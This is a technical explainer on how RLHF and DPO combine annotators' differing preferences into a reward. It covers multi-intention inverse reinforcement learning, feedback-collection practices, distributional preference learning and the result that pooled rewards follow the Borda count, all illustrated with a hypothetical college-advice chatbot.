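# Combining different people's preferences when training AI: single rewards, multiple objectives and separate models

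## How a reward is learned from a crowd with different intentions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. People called annotators compare responses that a model has written to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to learn a reward, a single number for how good a response is, and then train the model to write responses that score well. But annotators do not all want the same thing from a model, so developers also choose, knowingly or not, what that number represents when annotators disagree. Some researchers call what a person wants from the model an "intention" and represent it as that person's own reward function.

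*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer responses about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so after RLHF the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This helps the richer students a little, but the poorer ones lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

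Suppose 80% of the students are richer and 20% are poorer, a split that Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest, and the chatbot has three possible responses to a question about choosing a college. The utilities, meaning how much each response is worth to a student, are illustrative, not measured.

| Response | Richer students (80%) | Poorer students (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: omits financial aid | 0.80 | 0 |
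| B: gives it one line | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C: explains it fully | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. Moving from A to B lowers a richer student's utility by 0.05 and raises a poorer student's by 0.45. Comparing these amounts relies on the example's assumption that a point of utility means the same for both students.

### From comparisons to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. These comparisons are usually used in the second step of a three-step procedure. The classic example is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate good answers written by about 40 hired contractors.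 Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the pairs. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. In the last step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher, with no further human labels.

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

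$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training then searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable, by minimising

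$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the reward model puts $y_w$ ahead by 3, that comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss; if it puts $y_w$ behind by 3, the comparison adds about 3.05. Confident mistakes are expensive.

People also differ in how reliably they pick the response they value more. To model this, researchers multiply the reward gap by the choice sharpness $s$, so the probability of picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ becomes $\sigma(s\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)])$. (Several papers write $s$ as $\beta$, which has another meaning in RLHF.) With $s = 1$, a richer student in the example picks A over B 51% of the time, and a poorer student picks B over A 61% of the time. With $s = 10$, these figures rise to 62% and 99%.

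Pairwise choices can't establish everything in the table of utilities. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so the choices can only reveal differences in reward. They also determine only the product of sharpness and the reward gap, not each one separately. A student with a lot at stake can therefore make the same choices as one who just chooses very carefully.

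### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Developers do not simply push the policy towards the highest reward, because the reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those that annotators compared. Far away from them, a response can score highly and still be bad. The training goal therefore includes a charge for distance from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

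$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the responses.

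This goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the starting chatbot gives A, B and C a third each, and that the reward is the poorer students' utility alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy gives C 68%, B 23% and A 9%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives C more than 99%.

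Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same equation in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratio term is 0.36 for C and −0.64 for A, the $Z$ term is 0.64 for both, and the sums return the original 1.00 and 0. For a real language model $Z(x)$ is very expensive to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt only, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Write $g(y)$ for that log-ratio, $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, taken for the policy $\pi$ in training. Putting $\beta g$ in place of the reward turns the fitting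 loss into a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones. It makes the largest adjustments where the policy currently ranks a pair in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

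### One reward for everybody

The reward $r(x,y)$ in these equations depends on the prompt and the response but not on who made the choice, so the standard method assumes that everyone shares one reward. Liu and colleagues write that the model "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback". *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which extended DPO to several objectives, calls the standard approach "homogeneous preference alignment" and describes its reward as a stand-in for average labeller preferences. The fitting procedure treats whatever the shared reward fails to explain as chance. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the single reward, which is now implicit in the policy.

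*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person $i$ their own reward $r_i$, so that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2))$. Every step above then works for each $r_i$ separately, and each type has its own ideal policy. But the mathematics does not determine which reward to train on when one policy must respond to every type.

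To check whether its reward models generalised to new annotators, OpenAI split its contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices in the held-out group and 72.4% in the groups they were trained on. This is decent evidence that the models had not just memorised particular contractors' tastes, but much weaker evidence that they would predict the public's choices, because the contractors came from two vendors and had passed a screening test that OpenAI designed.

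### Why annotators disagree

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure does not show why they disagreed the rest of the time, and the right response depends on the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influenced a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Their cases yield four sources of disagreement.

People may want different things, as in the college example, where the difference comes from income, which the reward model never receives. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined by hand 100 contested examples from each of two preference datasets. It found disagreements over formatting, personal taste, and responses that suited users with different backgrounds and goals. Annotators also often disagreed about refusals, even when both responses were refusals and differed only in manner. Much of this disagreement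 is hard to call a mistake. Yet Nvidia left samples with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release as part of routine data cleaning.

A dataset may also mix several criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, one part records which response was more helpful and another records which was less harmful. The same person could rank a pair of responses in opposite ways under the two instructions, and merging the files removes the record of which instruction applied. OpenAI's contractors also switched criteria, putting helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

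Annotators' judgments can also depend on context missing from the recorded prompt and response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of the date, which matters if annotators' preferences shift with the day of the week or the month. Probably more often, the missing context is who the user is and what they want. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that they could guess wrong. Two annotators with identical values can disagree if one pictures a student with a tuition bill to pay and the other does not.

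Finally, people make errors. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from mixed-quality feedback, notes that even a single annotator may judge inconsistently over time. Choice sharpness, $s$, is the standard way to model this, though Liu and colleagues object that one value per annotator is too crude, since a person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others. Lowering $s$ also only makes choices closer to random, and no positive value of $s$ reverses a preference. A model that can vary only $s$ must therefore treat a poorer student who repeatedly picks C over A as a richer student with unsteady judgment, even though her preference is different.

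*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language research, makes a practical distinction between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it cannot. Different wants, mixed criteria and missing context mostly cause systematic variation. The sources of disagreement also interact. For example, different groups may consistently read an ambiguous sentence in different ways. Anonymous comparisons on a single pair cannot show whether disagreement is systematic or random. A shared reward that scores A 1.39 higher than B predicts that annotators will choose A 80% of the time, but the same figure would result if four-fifths of them always chose A and one-fifth always chose B.

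### Where "multiple intentions" comes from

The idea of fitting several rewards to one body of data is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Early methods treated all the behaviour as serving one goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues allowed for several goals. Their example is a driver who wants a safe trip to the store one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. They represented each intention as a set of weights on features of the situation, such as speed and collisions. Nobody had labelled the recorded behaviour by intention, so their algorithm clustered it while estimating the rewards.

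Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method in a highway simulator, where a person imitated four kinds of driver. The "Student" avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road, while "Demolition" hit every car and stayed on the road. The learner then received a new recording of the Student and had to drive in a way the Student would value. It did much better when it kept the intentions separate than when it treated all the recordings as one expert's work. We can't estimate from a toy highway with three features how much pooling harms a language model, but the failure is of the same kind. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also observed that much of the earlier work on learning from several experts assumed they all had the same reward and differed only in reliability. RLHF with a sharpness parameter for each annotator makes the same assumption.

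Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had to fix the maximum number of intentions beforehand, but Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, inferred the number from the data. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also inferred the number, but represented rewards with neural networks instead of weighted sums of features. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, applied multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning to location records from taxis in Porto, where drivers take different routes between the same two points, for instance because one passenger wants to save money and another wants to save time. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most of these methods still cannot handle large, continuous descriptions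 of a situation. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work on such continuous problems by first grouping similar recordings and then fitting a reward to each group.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) let the intention change partway through a recording. Their method recovered three rewards from the movements of ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 positions, and they identified these as seeking water, heading home and exploring. If this carries over to people, an annotator's intention can change too. For example, the student who wants one line about grants in October may want the full explanation when the bill arrives.

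Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, address the same problem for preference comparisons. They try to recover the range of preferences without telling the learner which annotator made each comparison, so far in simulated driving and robot control. A comparison provides less evidence than a demonstration, because a minute of driving contains many decisions made with one purpose, while a comparison contains only one decision. Without annotator identities, the learner also can't tell which comparisons came from the same person.

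### What a developer can do

Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or some robust aggregate. In practice, a developer has three choices and can combine them.

One approach is to combine everyone's preferences into a single reward and train one policy on it, so the chatbot treats every student the same way. The developer can choose the rule for combining preferences, but a rule applies even if they don't choose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling the comparisons and fitting a reward to them amounts to a voting method called the Borda count.

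Another option is to separate the criteria. Annotators judge, say, helpfulness and harmlessness in separate questions, the developer fits a reward to each, and a set of weights determines how much each reward counts. Zhou and colleagues do this, training a range of models with different weights for different users. This method removes the confusion caused by mixed instructions, but it helps the college chatbot less if the two groups of students disagree about what is helpful, because that disagreement is within a single criterion.

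The developer can instead fit a separate reward for each group or each person. Richer students would then get A and poorer students C, rather than both settling for B. To do this, the chatbot needs some sign of who is asking, such as a stated preference or the answers to a few test comparisons. If it receives only the question, it cannot tell the two students apart, so it cannot choose the right reward.

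## Collecting feedback so that disagreement can be seen

Training can separate groups or criteria only if the data distinguishes them. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, does not link comparisons to the people who made them, and only one person judged each prompt. Its 169,352 comparisons came from only 115 annotators, whom Anthropic did not balance by age, gender or ethnicity, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

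The main signs of poorly collected feedback are a skewed pool of annotators, missing annotator identifiers and only one judgment per pair of responses. With data like this, the college chatbot's developer could not tell whether poorer students wanted something different or some annotators were just careless. All three problems are much easier to prevent than to fix afterwards.

### Whom to recruit

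Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full pool still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

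Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much the choice of annotators matters. They drew small panels of participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model, and all-male panels tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 White participants seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for non-White participants. Similarly, in the college example, replacing C with A raises average utility from 0.60 to 0.64 but lowers the poorer students' utility from 1.00 to 0.

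*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, recommends recruiting annotators the way opinion polls recruit respondents, by first defining the target population and then filling quotas. Among 100 randomly chosen customers of the college chatbot, only about 20 would be poorer students. The developer could recruit more of them and later give each of their responses less weight to correct for the oversampling.

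Demographic quotas may miss the differences that matter, though. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, with ten people judging each scenario, and found that people's tendency to favour a given trait was similar across all the demographic groups recorded. It therefore helps to ask people directly what they want, as PRISM did. Their answers seem to last. When *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, 92% agreed that their original statement still reflected their preferences.

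### Recording who judged what

Every PRISM rating carries a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the participant's profile. This lets researchers group the ratings in ways nobody planned at the start, or train on one person's ratings at a time. The PRISM-X experiment depended on these identifiers. Returning participants compared first responses from four models without knowing which was which. They picked the model tuned to their own earlier ratings as best 31.8% of the time, and a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time. The gain is small, but researchers could not have measured it without identifiers. Identifiers also create a privacy risk, especially when people discuss religion or abortion, and PRISM's terms forbid users of the data from trying to unmask participants.

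PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses. Zhang and colleagues at Meta designed a larger dataset, Community Alignment, partly so that several people would judge the same responses. Its annotators come from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
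| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Several people need to judge the same pair of responses because some training methods depend on the share of people who prefer each one. With one judgment per pair, that share is always 0 or 100%, so the experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard comparisons with fewer than two labels. A small group of annotators may also include nobody from a minority. If a fifth of annotators are poorer students, three annotators chosen at random will include at least one of them 49% of the time, and ten will do so 89% of the time.

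Publishing only average scores hides disagreement, even when several annotators rated the same response. Nvidia first released HelpSteer2 with only the mean of its annotators' scores and added the individual scores later. A mean of 3 out of 5 could come from annotators who were all indifferent, or from some who loved the response and others who hated it.

### Choosing responses that people can disagree about

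Annotators can reveal a preference only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. For example, if the college chatbot never explains financial aid, no student can choose C.

Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, using responses they had selected to reflect different values. The responses varied in how secular or traditional they were, and in whether they stressed self-expression or economic and physical security. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Four responses drawn from the same model usually included no traditional one.

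To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one from 30% to 53%. They then fine-tuned models towards each kind of value. Models tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals only about as often as chance, while those tuned on the varied samples won around 70–90% of the time. This is good evidence that varied responses make preferences learnable, but GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and also judged the results, and real annotators would give noisier feedback.

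### Comparisons, ratings and separate questions

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much, or whether they would have been happy with either. PRISM participants instead rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Researchers can turn ratings into rankings, but not rankings into ratings. But rating is harder than comparing, which adds noise, and one person may give a response 70 when someone who likes it just as much gives it 50.

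Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried a third format, asking 20 Malaysians to mark each response as acceptable or not rather than choose a winner. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most judges accepted. For example, all three judges accepted pragmatic advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a response that weighed principle against career.

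The 79% figure can't establish that there are several valid cultural perspectives, though Chua and colleagues see it as evidence of them. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants unanimously accepted at least two responses for 21.5% of prompts, only slightly more than the 18% or so expected by chance. Their written reasons are better evidence, though few examples are published. The study does clearly show that forced choice hides a lot of approval, since participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

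A developer also has to decide whether to ask one overall question or a separate one for each criterion. Annotators answering an overall question weigh the criteria privately, whereas separate questions let the developer change the weights later without collecting new data. PRISM participants rated what mattered to them in the survey and again after each conversation. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, so asking people about their general priorities is a poor substitute for asking about particular responses.

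### What these choices do to a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied several of these choices and trained models on the results. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses on separate five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. An uncensored model wrote the responses, so some were offensive. About a quarter of recruits failed attention, speed or other quality checks, according to the paper's extended 2025 version.

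The separate scales showed that when participants rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. One overall score would have hidden this overlap. By the study's estimates, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

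Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. The first three rows below compare models trained on two groups' ratings, and the others compare a trained model with an untrained one.

| What varied | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness +0.049 |
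| | White instead of Black | Emotional awareness +0.046 |
| | Women instead of men | Toxicity −0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Toxicity −0.242 |
| | Three points | Toxicity −0.225 |
| | Two points | Toxicity −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | Toxicity −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | Toxicity −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | Toxicity −0.158 |
| | One rater's rating | Toxicity −0.146 |
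| | Unanimous ratings only | Toxicity −0.039 |

The group effects are small, at 3 to 5 percentage points, but statistically significant. They also depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of toxicity and awareness. Those ratings matched human experts' 85% of the time, but the groups differ on these same concepts, so a higher score doesn't mean that every group would find the model better.

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point scale rather than collecting new ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by simplifying ratings after collecting them, and some of that loss may come from having less data.

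Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting and about six times as much as using only unanimous ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But the comparison with unanimity is unfair, because raters differed on about 85% of responses, leaving little data to train on. Averaging also erases disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A likelier explanation is that using everyone's ratings helps, whether or not the training data records their disagreement.

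In a final experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against one another, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised awareness by only 0.029. But DPO on toxicity ratings alone had reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second criterion made that reduction smaller. Training on both also brought no significant gain in awareness over training on either criterion alone.

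### Telling disagreement from error

The 85% figure sounds dramatic, but it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues found values between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they examined, so people in the same group were far from unanimous. Alpha can't show why they disagreed, because careless people with the same preferences can produce the same value as careful people with different ones.

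Asking a person the same question twice helps to separate real disagreement from random error. Suppose everyone shares a preference and picks the response they prefer 90% of the time. A person's two answers will match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and so will the answers of two different people. If one person's answers match 82% of the time but two people's answers match only 60% of the time, random error can't explain the gap. The repeat question should come late enough that people don't remember their first answer.

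In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four models, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently, although some of the mismatch probably comes from the difference between rating and ranking.

Identifiers and overlapping judgments also let a developer see who agrees with whom. If richer and poorer students want opposite things on a set of pairs, and each student again makes the choice that fits their group 90% of the time, two students from the same group agree 82% of the time and two from different groups agree 18% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees with everyone about 50% of the time. This makes it easy to tell a careless annotator from a consistent minority, although the two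 look alike in anonymous data.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) automates this idea. The method measures how strongly each pair of annotators' choices vary together, uses this to estimate each person's reliability, and gives reliable people more weight in the vote. It needs no correct answers to compare the choices against, but it assumes that people make independent errors and that a majority wants the same thing. In simulated robot tasks with crowds of 7 to 15, the weighted vote usually beat a simple majority vote when reliability varied a lot. The method could also identify a minority with a different goal. Chhan and colleagues have not tested it on language models, and they note that public datasets rarely both identify annotators and have several of them judge the same items.

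Other statistical models estimate annotator error while fitting the reward, most commonly by giving each annotator their own choice sharpness. Liu and colleagues' survey describes versions in which sharpness varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, and methods that use estimated sharpness to decide whom to ask next. Choosing annotators this way saves money if they differ only in how careful they are, but it can make matters worse if they want different things. The shared reward mostly reflects the majority, so the poorer students look unreliable and the developer stops asking them. Before using such a method, a developer should check whether the "unreliable" annotators agree with one another.

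### Predicting a spread of scores

If a dataset has no identifiers, a developer can still look for signs that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning (DPL) for this purpose. Instead of one score, a DPL model predicts a spread of scores for each response, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler version the spread is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the logistic curve), and the chance that $y_1$ wins is

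$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose $y_1$ has the higher mean by 1 point. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it wins 92% of the time, and if both are 2, only 64%.

A nearly even split on one pair could mean that the two responses are equally good or that people disagree about them. Comparisons with other responses help to distinguish these two cases. A response that everyone finds mediocre nearly always loses to excellent responses and beats terrible ones, whereas a divisive response sometimes beats excellent ones and sometimes loses to terrible ones. The model can fit those mixed results only by giving the divisive response a wide spread of scores. In a second version of DPL, the model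 gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two camps as two separate peaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below 0.8, the option's utility equaled the number. Otherwise, a hidden coin flip set the utility to either twice the number or zero. DPL correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities only for the options that depended on the coin.

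To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate the explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much average scores differ between responses, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance of the scores for a single response. A value near 1 means the response explains almost all the variation in scores. The utilities in the college example give only about 0.03. The averages for A, B and C are close (0.64, 0.69 and 0.60), so nearly all the variation comes from which student is asking.

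In their main test, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained DPL models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, separately and together, without giving the models the instruction that applied.

| Training data | $r^2$, bell curve | $r^2$, fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, explained variance fell clearly when the data mixed two criteria. But no single threshold for a bad value works for every model, since 0.53 came from mixed data in the bell-curve model and from harmlessness data alone in the other version. A developer therefore needs a comparison, such as the same model trained on parts of the data. The researchers also knew which criteria they had mixed. On an unfamiliar dataset, a low value would suggest that hidden context matters without identifying it, so they recommend reading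 the responses with the widest spreads.

The spreads can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The fixed-score DPL model preferred it 32% of the time when they used its average score. When they instead scored each response by the low end of its spread, the rate fell to 13%, because answers that were helpful but harmful had wide spreads. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

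DPL does not identify which people hold which preferences. It also treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. In the college example, the students who value A most are the ones who value C least. If everyone always picks their favourite, A beats C in 80% of comparisons, but drawing the two scores independently from their true distributions would give 64%. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes a related method that predicts a distribution of preferences but trains the policy on the expected reward, which reduces the distribution to a single number.

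## What training on pooled comparisons does to disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that when people disagree, this score follows how often the response wins comparisons, which can differ a lot from how much people value it on average. The score doesn't show a developer that the dataset mixes different preferences, but distributional preference learning can warn them of this.

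### Fitted rewards follow the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win. If a prompt has $m$ possible responses, the count for response $y$ is its average chance of winning against the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a Bradley-Terry reward model is fitted to pooled comparisons, it gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when that response has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes that annotators see every pair equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. The result doesn't depend on why annotators disagree. Random mistakes, inconsistent instructions and different preferences are all counted in the same win rates.

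The result follows from the fitting loss. Training can no longer improve the fit when, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side adds up the win rates the reward model predicts for a response, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. The predictions may be wrong for individual pairs, but their total is correct for each response. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher total must have a higher reward.

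Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ranking responses by wins gives the same order as ranking them by average utility when people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. This roughly holds if annotators want the same thing and only misjudge responses by random amounts. It doesn't hold for the college chatbot, because response A divides the two groups of students far more than response B does.

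### The college chatbot's pooled reward

The table below gives each response's average utility in the college example and its average win rate at two levels of choice sharpness.

| Response | Average utility | Win rate, $s=1$ | Win rate, $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits financial aid | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B: gives it one line | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| C: explains it fully | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

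At sharpness $s=1$, richer students pick A over B 51.2% of the time and poorer students 38.9%, so with an 80:20 split A wins 48.8% of pooled comparisons with B. A beats C 51.3% of the time, so its average win rate is 50%. B ranks first, and the whole ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

At a sharpness of $s=20$, the richer students pick A over B 73% of the time and the poorer students almost never do. A now beats B in 58% of the pooled comparisons and C in 80%, so A gets the highest reward. The top option switches from B to A at a sharpness of about 8.4, even though nobody's utilities have changed.

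The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. The difference in value between A and B is nine times as large for a poorer student as for a richer one (0.45 against 0.05). The curve is almost straight near its middle, so at $s=1$ the poorer student's choices are also about nine times as far from an even split (11 percentage points against 1.2). At $s=20$ the richer student's choices are 23 points from an even split and the poorer student's are 50, the maximum. Decisive choices don't show how much people care, so if everyone always picked their favourite, A would beat both rivals 80% of the time whether C was worth 1 or 1,000 to the poorer students.

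When annotators disagree, more careful annotation can make the pooled reward worse at finding the response with the highest average utility, because it removes the hesitation that helped show who had little at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward model can also be wrong when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Suppose that X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X could easily have the highest average utility, but the reward model ranks Y first because Y's average win rate is about 70% and X's is 51%.

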